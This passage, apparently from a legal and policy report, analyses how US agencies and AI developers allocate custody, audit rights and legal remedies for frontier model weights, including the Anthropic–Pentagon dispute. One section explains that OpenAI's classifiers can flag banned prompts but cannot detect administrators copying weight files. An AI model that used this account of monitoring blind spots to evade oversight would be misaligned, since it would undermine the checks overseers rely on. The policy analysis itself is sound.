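The June version might extend testing beyond the model's answers. The law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) notes that GSA expanded its definition of a large language model to include the "integrated technical and operational environment" that runs the model for government data. An official could argue that the right to assess the model now includes scanning the servers around it. The developer would answer that the tests GSA described in March concern bias, truthfulness and safety. Even the official's reading would not cover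 a training cluster or backup archive that never touches government data.

An agency would learn more about custody from a less prominent duty in the June version, which would require the contractor to disclose every model it uses and every company that fills one of GSA's four supply-chain roles. The disclosure would be due within 120 days of starting work unless the contract sets another date. One of those roles is the system operator, the company that hosts and runs the model, so the agency would learn who has custody of at least the copy of the weights that serves it. The contractor would also have to give 30 days' notice before changing the operator.

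The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objects that a contractor using another company's model often learns of changes only if the vendor publishes release notes. It wants the notice duty to cover only what the contractor knows or could reasonably discover.

GSA's March draft also required companies to log any staff access to government data and let the government see the log. The same logging software could probably record who opens the weight files, but GSA did not ask for that.

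### What a developer can learn about a government deployment

When an accredited cloud company hosts the model, the developer's private contract with that company determines what the developer can see. The developer might negotiate for a log of every attempt to read the stored weights, but it is less likely to see the agency's prompts or everything the host's administrators do.

To see information on a classified network, a person needs a clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a "need to know" the information for government work. A company's interest in protecting a trade secret may not count as a need to know, so officials could refuse to show the logs even to a cleared employee. If an employee did see the logs and found a problem, he might be unable to describe it to the company's uncleared lawyers, who would have to decide whether to bring a claim.

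The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA), the main law on agencies' computer security, requires agencies to report incidents to CISA and major ones to Congress, but it does not require them to tell a supplier whose trade secrets were on the system. An agency that loses a developer's weights has no deadline for telling the developer, comparable to the contractors' 72-hour deadline, unless the contract sets one.

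#### OpenAI's claim of independent verification

In its post on the classified-network agreement, OpenAI says its deployment architecture will let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". The red lines are bans on mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. OpenAI is claiming that it can check how the military uses the model, which is different from checking who can copy the weights.

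The company's one example of how it will verify compliance is running and updating classifiers. A classifier could flag a prompt that asks for help with a banned use, and perhaps a flood of queries from someone trying to imitate the model. It would not detect an administrator copying the weight files, because copying them sends no request to the model. Someone with a clearance would also have to read the alerts and have permission to act on them.

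OpenAI quotes contract language only on the limits of use. That language allows the department to use the system for lawful purposes consistent with "well-established safety and oversight protocols", but does not identify the protocols or the overseer. The passage about verification is OpenAI's own description of the deployment. The quoted clauses do not mention access logs, site inspections or notice of an intrusion.

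The February 27 amendment confirms the placement of engineers, and its redacted "System Oversight" section could contain the right to verify or even to inspect. OpenAI does not say which decisions or records its cleared safety researchers will see.

OpenAI says it has the right to end the contract over a violation, but that right would be of little use if the company couldn't detect one. In its post, OpenAI also mentions a planned working group of AI developers, cloud companies and defense officials. Developers could use the group to press for common rules on logs and incident notices, but OpenAI describes it only as a forum for dialogue.

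### Why agencies restrict audits by vendors

Commercial software licences often let the vendor audit the customer and bill it for any unlicensed use. GSA's commercial clause, GSAR 552.212-4, allows these audits but makes the vendor pay for them. The agency can dispute any resulting charge and owes nothing until the dispute ends. A duty to pay whatever an auditor found could violate the Anti-Deficiency Act.

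GSA wrote those terms for vendors that count users. An audit of how an agency stores model weights would require much more access, which GSA's clause does not give vendors. The vendor's own licence would have to grant it, and the agency would still have to follow its rules on classified information, personal data and building access.

Agencies also have a practical reason to refuse inspections by vendors. An agency may buy software from hundreds of companies, and if each could inspect the agency's servers, the inspections would give thieves and spies a way in.

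### The voluntary accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit named the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

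An outside auditor could find weaknesses in how a developer secures its model weights that no federal official has a right to look for. But the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, and Trump himself called it "morally binding". It does not amend any agency's contract, so a contracting officer could not use it to demand an auditor's report or withhold payment from a company that never hired an auditor.

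The accord's main commitments cover the companies' own controls, so they would not give a developer a right to inspect a government site. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which may host other companies' weights, are not signatories. An agency could turn part of the accord into a contract right by requiring the developer to share the auditor's findings on weight storage each year.

### The audit clause each side would want

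An agency that depends on a model would want an independent assessor to check, at least once a year, every system that stores the weights, including the cloud host's. It would also want a report of any serious weakness, and access to logs and staff soon after a break-in.

A developer would worry that a detailed report on its defenses could help a thief, and that each agency with a copy would be another place to steal it from. The assessors might work for a competitor on other contracts. The developer's servers also hold other customers' data, and dozens of agencies might each demand an inspection. A reseller cannot hand over information about a model's internal workings that only the developer has, an objection the Coalition raises to the June draft.

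The Coalition wants agencies to accept published evidence instead, including SOC 2 reports (an outside accountant's examination of a company's controls), ISO 27001 security certificates and FedRAMP documents. One assessment for all customers would be much cheaper. But these assessments cover only the systems a company puts forward, so an agency would need to confirm that those systems include the servers storing the weights. The parties could also agree to let officials read the full report at the developer's office without keeping a copy.

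A developer whose weights are stored at a government site would want a log of every person and program that read the files, and a yearly inspection by its own cleared staff or an agreed third party. It would also want notice of any suspected intrusion within 72 hours, the same deadline its customers impose on it.

The government could object that the logs might show when a military unit was busy, and that early notice could reveal a secret investigation into the intruder. After the dispute with Anthropic over how the military used Claude, officials might also suspect that a developer would use inspections to police how they use the model.

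A narrower clause would answer some of these objections. The log could record which account opened a weight file, when, and how much data it copied, without recording any prompts. An inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, could check the site and send the developer a short unclassified statement that the number of copies was correct. The government could delay notice of an intrusion during an investigation if the contract set a deadline for the notice and the developer's time to bring a claim started only when it received the notice. The developer would still have to trust the government's account of the site, and a finding that something was wrong would be the hardest to get declassified.

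## Remedies when weights are exposed

If a developer learns that someone has copied its weights, its legal position depends on which copy the thief took.

A developer keeps identical copies of a model's weights on its own servers, in a cloud company's data centre and at a classified site that the Defense Department runs. Each custodian has promised in writing to take reasonable care of its copy. The department has paid $2 million for the model under a prototype agreement. An intruder uses an old administrator account, which one custodian's staff had wanted to close, to copy the weights but no government data. A foreign company then sells a cheap service using the stolen model, and the developer loses $200 million in profit.

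| Copied from | Duty breached | Claimant and forum | Measure of damages | Who bears the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's systems | The developer's security promise to the department | The department, through the agreement's dispute procedure or a federal district court | The department's own costs, or three times its loss if the developer lied about security | The developer |
| The cloud host's systems | The host's promise to the developer | The developer, in the court or arbitration that their contract names | Contract damages, up to any cap | The developer |
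| The classified site | The department's promise to the developer | The developer, probably in the Court of Federal Claims | Direct damages, up to any cap | The developer |

### Copied from the developer's own systems

If the weights are stolen from the developer's own servers, the developer can sue only the thief. The department has lost little, because the model still works and the intruder took no government data. The department could claim what it spent checking its own systems, up to any cap, but its other remedies could cost the developer much more.

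#### Termination, follow-on work and exclusion

Under DARPA's template, the department could end the agreement without giving a reason. The two sides would then negotiate a settlement, which could cover commitments that the developer cannot cancel. The termination article does not require a refund of milestone payments, so the developer would probably keep the $2 million. Under an ordinary commercial contract, the government could terminate for cause, owe nothing for services it had not accepted, and seek the extra cost of a replacement.

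Losing the follow-on production contract could be worse for the developer, because it could be worth more than the prototype agreement. Under DARPA's template, the government "may" award follow-on work after the developer successfully completes the whole agreement, but does not have to. An official who no longer trusted the developer's security could decline to award it.

If the department gave the work to a competitor instead, the developer could file a bid protest, a lawsuit that challenges the award. According to Mondaq, the Court of Federal Claims ruled in July 2024 that a request for follow-on production offers counts as a procurement, so the court can hear protests about it. In February 2025, in a case Raytheon brought, the court went further and called itself the "de facto forum" for protests over the Defense Department's other transactions.

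The court still ruled against Raytheon, upholding the government's choice of Northrop Grumman for a $650 million missile defense agreement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Northrop Grumman, US Defeat Raytheon's Missile System Protest* (2025). A developer whose weights had just been exposed would have a harder case than Raytheon, since security is an obvious reason to prefer another company. If the department bought nothing, the developer would have no award to protest.

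The government can also exclude a company from new contracts. An agency can debar a contractor, usually for up to three years, for serious misconduct or a serious failure to perform, and other agencies normally follow the debarment. Officials are supposed to use debarment to protect the government rather than to punish, so a developer that had closed the account and repaired its systems would have a good argument against it. A separate supply-chain-risk designation can exclude a company too, but neither measure compensates anyone for the theft.

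#### The False Claims Act

The False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each false claim, from anyone who knowingly submits false claims for federal money. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. The act covers requests for payment under any kind of federal agreement, including prototype agreements. A company may be liable if it misstated its security to win a contract or get paid, but a break-in alone does not make it liable.

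The Justice Department has used the act against contractors with weak cybersecurity. These are five of its settlements from 2025:

| Company | Month | Amount | What the government alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health Net Federal Services and its parent, Centene | February | $11.25 million | Health Net falsely certified its security while administering a military health programme |
| MORSECORP | March | $4.6 million | It reported a security score of 104 out of 110 and was slow to correct it after a consultant calculated minus 142 |
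| Raytheon and Nightwing | May | $8.4 million | Raytheon did work for 29 defense contracts and subcontracts on a system without the required controls |
| Illumina | July | $9.8 million | It sold agencies gene-sequencing systems with security vulnerabilities |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | September | $875,000 | A laboratory lacked antivirus software, and the department received a false security score |

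These companies settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. All five cases involved the security of government information or of products that agencies bought, not model weights. In the Illumina case, the Justice Department maintained that the claims for payment were false whether or not anyone had broken into the systems. A developer could therefore face a case even if no one stole its weights, although a theft would attract investigators.

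Employees can also start these cases by suing as whistleblowers on the government's behalf, and they keep part of the recovery. The whistleblower in the MORSECORP case received $851,000. In the imaginary theft, the staff who had wanted to close the old account would know whether the company had told the department that it closed such accounts promptly.

Suppose the developer had made that statement and its managers knew it was false. The government could claim a loss of at most the $2 million it paid, which the False Claims Act would triple to $6 million before penalties. But the department received a working model, so a court might find that its real loss was much smaller. The government would also have to show that the false statement was material, meaning that it mattered to the decision to pay. The Supreme Court called this standard "demanding" in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar*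 (2016). If officials had known about the old account and kept paying, the developer would have a strong defense.

A developer's false certification could relate much more directly to model weights if the Defense Department writes the security rules that section 1513 requires, because it would misstate the security of the weights themselves. Even then, the government and any whistleblower would share the recovery, and victims of the stolen model's misuse would receive none of it.

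### Copied from a cloud host's systems

If the intruder copied the weights from the cloud company, the developer would sue that company under their private contract. The old administrator account would be good evidence that the cloud company had not taken reasonable care. But cloud contracts commonly exclude lost profits and cap other damages, so the developer might recover the cost of its investigation but little of the $200 million.

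The developer could also consider a trade secret claim. Trade secret law covers people who take a secret by improper means, or who use or disclose one they should know is stolen. A claim would fit the intruder and the foreign company, but probably not a host that was only careless.

The department's contract with the host would not help much. Its security duties mainly protect government data, and the intruder took none. Because the developer did not sign the contract, it could enforce the terms only by showing that the parties meant them to benefit the developer directly, which courts seldom accept.

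The outcome could change if the department had received its own copy of the weights and uploaded it to its account with the same cloud company. The department would then have promised to take care of that copy, and the developer could claim against the government for the host's lapse, arguing that the department remained responsible for the copy after handing it to a supplier. A careful custody clause would settle this by making the agency responsible for any host it chooses.

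Proving which copy leaked may be the hardest part of a claim. The Court of Federal Claims hears claims only against the United States, so a developer that suspected both the host and the government's classified site would probably need two lawsuits. Each defendant could blame the other, and the developer might lose both cases even if one of them was certainly responsible.

Putting a distinct mark on each copy of the weights would reduce the risk that nobody can identify the source of a leak. The parties could also agree in advance that each custodian will pay a fixed share if the source can't be identified. The government's share would have to be a definite sum that the agency had set aside.

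### Copied from a government-run classified site

At the classified site, the developer has a direct complaint against the government, which promised to take reasonable care but left an unneeded account open. To recover anything, the developer must show that the promise binds the government and that a court can hear the claim. It must then prove its loss, possibly without access to the evidence.

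#### Whether the promise binds the government

A federal official can bind the government only if he has actual authority to do so. A contractor cannot rely on an official's apparent authority, even though companies can often rely on a manager's apparent authority in ordinary business.

In 2005, Glenn Dean, the officer in charge of small arms at the Army's infantry centre, signed a confidentiality agreement with Liberty Ammunition, which showed the Army a new bullet design. Liberty later sued, arguing that the Army's new rifle rounds used its protected technology. In *Liberty Ammunition, Inc. v. The United States* (2014), the U.S. Court of Federal Claims awarded the company $15,617,533.68 for patent infringement, though the trial judge found the confidentiality agreement unenforceable.

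The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for these cases, overturned the patent award in 2016. It agreed, however, that the confidentiality agreement did not bind the government because Dean lacked authority to sign it. Under its opinion in *Liberty Ammunition, Inc. v. United States*, authority can be implied only when an official could not do his job without it. Dean met companies every week but had signed fewer than five such agreements in over two years, so the court found that signing them was not integral to his job. Judge Pauline Newman dissented on this point, noting that Dean had signed for the "United States Government, Department of Defense" so that the Army could receive the inventor's proprietary information.

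The same problem could arise with weights. A developer might have no contract claim over copied weights even if the officer in charge of the classified site had signed a receipt promising to guard the storage drives. DARPA's template also replaces all earlier understandings, oral or written, and only the company and DARPA's agreements officer can change it. A developer should get the agreements officer's signature on the custody terms before it delivers the weights.

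Even a contracting officer's approval may not be enough if the promise exceeds the officer's authority. *Judge Largely Axes Protest Over NASA Movie Production Deal* (Lyskawa, 2026) reported that a film production company lost its claims over a 10-year lease because the NASA contracting officer lacked authority to make a long-term contract.

#### Whether the Court of Federal Claims can hear the case

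The Contract Disputes Act, the usual route for a contractor's claim, covers only procurement contracts, and a prototype agreement is not one. *Within the Orbit of the Court of Federal Claims* (McDowell, 2022) examines the alternatives. Federal district courts can hear contract claims against the government only up to $10,000. The boards of contract appeals could help only if both sides agreed to use them for alternative dispute resolution. That leaves the Court of Federal Claims, under the Tucker Act.

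The Tucker Act covers claims on "any express or implied contract with the United States", but the claimant must also show that the agreement entitles it to money if the government breaches. Courts normally presume this for contracts but have refused to do so for grants and cooperative agreements, in which the government may receive nothing in return. McDowell argues that prototype agreements belong with contracts because the government pays and gets a prototype. Defense Department guidance also accepts that the court can hear disputes about them.

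The Court of Federal Claims first allowed a damages claim over an other transaction in 2017. Spectre Corporation had an agreement with NASA to develop pressure sensors, and it claimed more than $47 million when the relationship failed. Morrison Foerster's *Court of Federal Claims Asserts Jurisdiction Over OTA Claim* (2017) points out that neither side had argued about whether the agreement was a contract, so the judge assumed it was. The law firm thought the result was correct but the precedent weaker than it should have been.

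Spectre's case did not resolve the doubt. The government won in August 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *Other Transactions vs Procurement Contracts* (2025). Spectre appealed, but the two sides agreed to end the appeal, and the Federal Circuit dismissed it in a one-page order without ruling on the law (*Spectre Corp. v. United States*, 2025).

The Raytheon ruling on bid protests supports the developer only indirectly. The Tucker Act has separate provisions for protests and damages claims, and Morrison Foerster warned in 2017 that courts read "contract" differently in the two. The government could accept that the court can review the award of a prototype agreement but still dispute the court's power to award damages when an agency breaches the agreement. Still, most specialists expect the court to hear such claims, and the hypothetical developer would probably get past this stage.

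The parties could remove most of the risk by stating in the agreement that a breach entitles the injured side to money damages. McDowell wants Congress to require a clause that lets contractors seek those damages in the Court of Federal Claims. She also proposes that courts read the clause into any agreement that omits it, as they already do with some mandatory clauses in ordinary contracts. She worries that companies new to government work, which these agreements are meant to attract, won't know to ask for it.

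DARPA's template leaves unclear whether a developer could sue for damages. It limits damages to direct losses, which implies that a party can recover some damages. But it also allows disputes "only" under its own procedure, so the government could argue that the developer had to finish that procedure before suing, or that the outcome was final. The template requires notice within three months, while the Court of Federal Claims otherwise allows six years to bring a claim.

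#### What a court might award

The developer would ask for its lost $200 million. Under DARPA's template, the limit on damages would reduce the claim to the $2 million the department had paid, and the bar on lost profits might reduce it further. If the agreement had no such limits, the developer would still have to prove its lost profits with reasonable certainty. Spectre's claim included $45 million in anticipated profits, and Spectre recovered nothing.

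The developer also needs a specific promise from the government. *Sunrez Corp. v. United States* (2025) concerned a research contract that broke down over data rights. The company's one remaining claim was that the government had breached the general duty of good faith that the law implies in every contract, and the U.S. Court of Federal Claims rejected it.

Under 28 U.S.C. 1498(b), a copyright owner can also sue the United States for infringement in the Court of Federal Claims and recover "reasonable and entire compensation". The claim comes from a statute rather than the agreement, so a developer could argue that the agreement's cap does not apply. Two recent cases about unlicensed copies show that the compensation can be much less than the asking price.

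The Navy licensed 3D graphics software from a German company, Bitmanagement, for up to 20 simultaneous users. It then made the software available on more than 429,000 computers, and the program meant to count simultaneous users did not work. Bitmanagement asked for $200 per copy, or $85.9 million. The trial court awarded $154,400, about 36 cents per copy, plus interest-like delay costs. The Federal Circuit upheld the award in *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2025).

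The judges based the award on the price the two sides would have agreed for the Navy's actual use in a hypothetical negotiation. An agency that made 50 extra copies of a developer's weights but ran only a few could therefore owe very little. The appeals court applies this method when the owner cannot show lost sales, lost licences or a fall in the copyright's value. A developer whose weights had reached a competitor might be able to show all three and claim a larger sum.

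In the other case, the Defense Department had licensed health-data software called TETRA from 4DD Holdings. The licence allowed one backup copy. The software could detect extra copies, but its monitoring tools were a risk to the department's secure networks, so the company relied on the government to police itself. A developer with weights at a classified site would also have to rely on the government.

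The government's main contractor made thousands of unauthorised copies of 4DD's software, according to the Federal Circuit's *4DD Holdings, LLC v. United States* (2026). 4DD asked for more than $5 billion, and the trial court awarded about $12.7 million, valuing copies in the computers' working memory at zero. In July 2026 the appeals court sent part of the case back. It held that the trial judge could base damages on a hypothetical negotiation but could not count the programme's later cancellation against 4DD, because nobody could have foreseen it. Wiley's *Federal Circuit Vacates $12.7M Software Infringement Award Against Government* (2026) suggests that this could increase the award. In September, Lyskawa's *Contractor Seeks Redo After Fed. Circ. Vacates $12.7M Award* (2026) reported that 4DD had asked the full court to rehear the case.

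It is unsettled whether copyright protects weights, because a training program sets the numbers and copyright normally requires a human author. Even if it does, section 1498(b) covers only copying by the government, or by a contractor acting with its authorisation or consent. In the imaginary theft, the intruder copied the weights without anyone's consent, so the claim would probably fail. The claim would be stronger if the site's staff had made extra copies and the intruder had taken one, though the developer would still have to prove that the extra copy caused its loss.

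#### When disclosure is a taking

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property for this purpose. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data on its pesticides, and it objected to a law that let the agency disclose the data and use it when considering competitors' applications.

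The result depended on what the government had promised when it received the data. Between 1972 and 1978, the law let companies mark their data as trade secrets and limited what the EPA could do with it. The Court held that disclosing data from that period could be a taking. Monsanto had no claim for data it submitted after 1978, because it knew then that the EPA could use and disclose the data and so had no reasonable expectation of secrecy.

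Whether a developer can seek compensation for a taking of its weights depends on the wording of the licence. If the developer delivered the weights under a written promise of confidentiality, and an authorised official then gave them to a rival contractor, it could argue that the government had taken its trade secret. It could not make that argument if it had granted the government unlimited rights. Compensation would normally be the secret's fair market value, and a contractual cap might not limit it because the claim comes from the Constitution.

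The government would reply that the dispute is about a contract, and courts usually resolve contract disputes through contract remedies. But a takings claim can survive when the contract claims fail. In a case reported in *Contract Claims Trimmed In Missile Antenna Seizure Fight* (Lotshaw, 2025), the Air Force had seized a company's surplus missile antennas. A judge dismissed the company's contract claims but let its takings claim proceed.

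In the hypothetical theft, an intruder took the weights and the government was at most careless. The Tucker Act excludes torts, so a negligence claim would have to go to a federal district court under the Federal Tort Claims Act. That act excludes claims based on many policy decisions by officials and on anything done by the government's contractors. If a private company ran the classified site, as one runs Los Alamos, the government could argue that the company was responsible.

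A developer can sometimes still bring a tort claim over lost secrets. In *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals v. FDA* (2005), a federal appeals court let a drug maker sue after the Food and Drug Administration put the company's trade secrets on a public website. The court reasoned that officials had no discretion to disclose trade secrets. Officials have more discretion over how to secure a computer network, so a developer's claim over weights stolen from one would be weaker.

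#### When the evidence is secret

To prove its case, the developer would need to show how the site's accounts worked, who had access and how the intruder got in. The government could object that these details are state secrets, and if a judge agreed, the case might end.

*General Dynamics v. United States* (2011) began when the Navy cancelled the A-12, a stealth aircraft, because the contractors were behind schedule. The Navy demanded back about $1.35 billion it had already paid. The contractors, General Dynamics and a company that later became part of Boeing, argued that the government had caused the delay by withholding what it knew about stealth technology, and they claimed about $1.2 billion. The courts could not examine their argument without revealing secrets.

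The Supreme Court left both sides where they had been when they went to court. The contractors kept the $1.35 billion, and the government did not have to pay the $1.2 billion. This was about equally bad for both sides, because each already held a large sum that the other wanted.

The rule would leave the developer where it stood on the day it sued, with $2 million from the department and a loss of $200 million. The decision dealt with a contractor's defense to the government's claim, but a contractor that starts the lawsuit is unlikely to do better if its own evidence is secret.

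The Court pointed out that contractors can negotiate the timing and amount of payments with this risk in mind. A developer could ask the department to put a fixed sum in escrow before the weights arrive at the site. The escrow agent would pay the developer after an event that anyone can verify without classified evidence, such as the marked copy appearing for sale. The department would need money available for this, so the sum would still be far below $200 million, but the developer could collect it without a trial.

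### Why no remedy recovers a copy

Most of these remedies are monetary. The Court of Federal Claims can award money for a broken contract or a taking, but it generally cannot order an agency to return or delete a file. Section 1498(b) makes compensation the copyright owner's only remedy against the government, so the owner cannot use copyright to stop the agency from running a copy.

A developer has stronger remedies against the thief, at least in theory. Under federal trade secret law, a judge can forbid use of the weights and, in extraordinary cases, order their seizure before the holder learns of the lawsuit. These remedies require a known person and a place within the court's reach. The foreign company in the hypothetical theft could ignore the order, and even if it obeyed, it could already have passed on a copy.

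In the Monsanto case, the Supreme Court explained that the owner of a trade secret loses the property interest in it once it is disclosed to others. If someone posted the weights publicly, a court could still punish that person but would have difficulty stopping thousands of strangers who had downloaded the weights from using them.

Deletion can damage the developer's case by destroying evidence of how many copies existed. While 4DD was negotiating with the government over its unlicensed copies, an official ordered the deletion of every copy at the department's test centre. The trial court imposed about $1.1 million in sanctions and drew conclusions against the government from the missing evidence, but nobody could recover the copies to count them. A developer should therefore ask the custodian to record the number of copies and keep the access logs before anyone deletes anything.

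Once weights are exposed, the developer can do more for itself than a court can. It can warn its other custodians, close the route the intruder used, and replace the model with a better one sooner than planned. A newer model would make the stolen one less useful to a competitor, but would make little difference to a criminal who only needs a model without safeguards.

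## How much bargaining power each side has

Courts cannot retrieve a model once it has been copied, so a developer has to secure its protections before delivering the model. The protections it can get depend on how much each side needs the deal and what each can do to the other if talks fail.

### What the government's business is worth

Federal agencies pay frontier developers very little. In 2025, the Defense Department committed just under $2 million at award to each of four developers, and civilian agencies bought access for a dollar or less. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. That is about 40,000 times what the department committed to the company and about 100 times the combined ceilings of its prototype agreements with the four developers.

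Losing the customers who sell to the military would cost a developer far more than losing the military itself. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and similar customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling in the company's lawsuit against the department. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

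Anthropic had an incentive to estimate high, and its estimate assumed that every measure stayed in force. The government responded with news stories about the company's growth that spring, but Judge Rita Lin gave them little weight because she had already blocked the measures by then. Even a tenth of the estimate would far exceed the value of the prototype agreement. The government's financial power over a developer therefore comes mainly from its influence over other buyers.

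### What each side can do to the other

| Lever | Who holds it | What it can achieve | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation and classified access | Government | Keeps an unapproved model off secret networks | Approval is slow, so few replacements are ready at once |
| Termination for convenience | Government | Ends a purchase without a reason | Leaves the developer's private sales alone |
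| Rival suppliers | Government | Provides a replacement | Switching takes months |
| Open-weight models | Government | Provides a copy that no developer can withdraw | The best closed models may be more capable |
| Supply-chain-risk designation | Government | Keeps the developer out of other contractors' defense work | Courts can review it |
| Defense Production Act | Government | Might compel a developer to supply its model | Its use against a developer's licence terms is untested |
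| Scarce capability | Developer | Makes an agency want this model and no other | Competitors catch up |
| Custody of the weights | Developer | Lets it cut off a model it hosts | Ends when a copy goes to a network the developer cannot reach |
| Control of updates | Developer | Lets it withhold newer versions | The old copy keeps working |
| Refusal | Developer | Preserves its terms | Costs it the business, and perhaps more |

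Accreditation can give either side bargaining power. The Defense Department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, and the same slow process then held back Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) described Claude in March 2026 as reportedly the only frontier model on the department's classified systems. By May the department had agreements with eight companies for those networks, and Anthropic had lost much of its advantage.

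The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept and prioritise orders that the national defense requires. It applies most clearly when a company already sells the product and the government wants its orders filled first. It is much less certain that an official could use it to remove the usage limits from a licence or make a developer retrain a model. The act also protects companies from damages for complying with an order. In *Hercules*, the Agent Orange case, the Supreme Court read that protection as immunity from claims, not a promise of reimbursement. If the act forced a developer to install its weights at a government site and they were stolen, the developer might therefore have a defense against outsiders' claims but no compensation for its own loss.

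While a model runs on the developer's own servers, custody is the developer's strongest source of bargaining power. Anthropic had already given up custody on the classified networks, and the government did not dispute before Judge Lin that the company cannot see or control a model deployed there. The deployed model stays the same until the company trains a complete replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving. A developer in this position can withhold its next model but cannot stop the customer from running the current one.

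### How the talks with Anthropic failed

The department began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, in March 2025. Anthropic had loosened its standard usage policy for the department. By January 2026 the policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

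In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two prohibitions. From December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the under secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract wording. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January order on lawful-use language left Michael less room to compromise.

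Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to an Anthropic executive's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's capabilities and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns or would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 (5:01 according to the company's complaint) to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation treats a supplier as a danger while the act treats it as essential. Lin later counted this inconsistency against the government.

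Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He said Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months.

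The department's phase-out of Anthropic's products was a sign of how much it still depended on Claude. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei a draft and wrote that the two sides were "very close". On March 5 the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove the products. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) summarises a CNBC report that the Pentagon used the company's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed.

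#### The Pentagon's case

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* describes the department's position as being that it, not a private company, must decide which functions are safe for its AI tools. Unlike a software supplier, the president and the defense secretary answer to voters, Congress and the courts for how the military fights. The law already limits surveillance and the use of force. If those limits are too loose, Congress can tighten them for every supplier at once, whereas a company can rewrite its policy whenever its managers change their minds.

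Commanders also need to know before an operation that a tool will work. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Arguing during a strike about whether it counts as autonomous warfare would be dangerous. Anthropic also trains some restrictions into the model, so the department could worry that a future version would refuse work the contract allowed.

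The problem extends through the supply chain because weapons makers are a large part of it. If their subcontractors' AI tools exclude weapons work, planners have to track which tasks each supplier's models may do. In a November 20 CNBC interview, Michael complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two prohibitions in the court record, so he may have been describing the company's ordinary commercial terms.

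In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a vendor that supplies a mission-critical system and then keeps control over which lawful military uses are allowed, because this leaves the military uncertain about its own equipment.

#### Anthropic's case

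Anthropic based its argument on what it knew about Claude. It had never tested the model for lethal autonomous warfare and did not believe the model could do it reliably, and a mistake could kill people. Manufacturers routinely state what their products cannot safely do without being seen as claiming command over the armies that buy them.

Amodei told the department that AI makes possible a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A promise to obey the law would not cover that surveillance, so the company wanted the contract to cover it.

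Anthropic also denied seeking a veto. The department had worked under these limits without recording any supply-chain concern, and had granted the company a high-level clearance during that time. The limits were only written terms, since Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the military used the model. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. On this view, the department could have fully solved its problem by buying from another supplier, but chose to punish the company for explaining its refusal in public.

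The Pentagon's arguments are good reasons not to buy a model with unwelcome limits, but weaker reasons for keeping Anthropic out of other companies' defense work. Lin agreed that the department could choose any vendor it liked, and Anthropic did not claim otherwise. To keep Anthropic out of other companies' work, the department needed to show that Anthropic might tamper with its models. It conceded in court that Claude was in itself no riskier than any other opaque AI model, which left only its argument that it no longer trusted the company. The two courts that heard the dispute disagreed about whether this was enough.

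### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes, and the company had to challenge the designations separately. A court struck down one and a court upheld the other, so news reports of either outcome are correct.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
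| Early ruling | March 26: blocked the government's measures | April 8: declined to pause the designation |
| The risk that the statute describes | An adversary may sabotage, maliciously alter or otherwise subvert a system | A person may sabotage, maliciously alter, extract data from or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Final ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: upheld, two votes to one |

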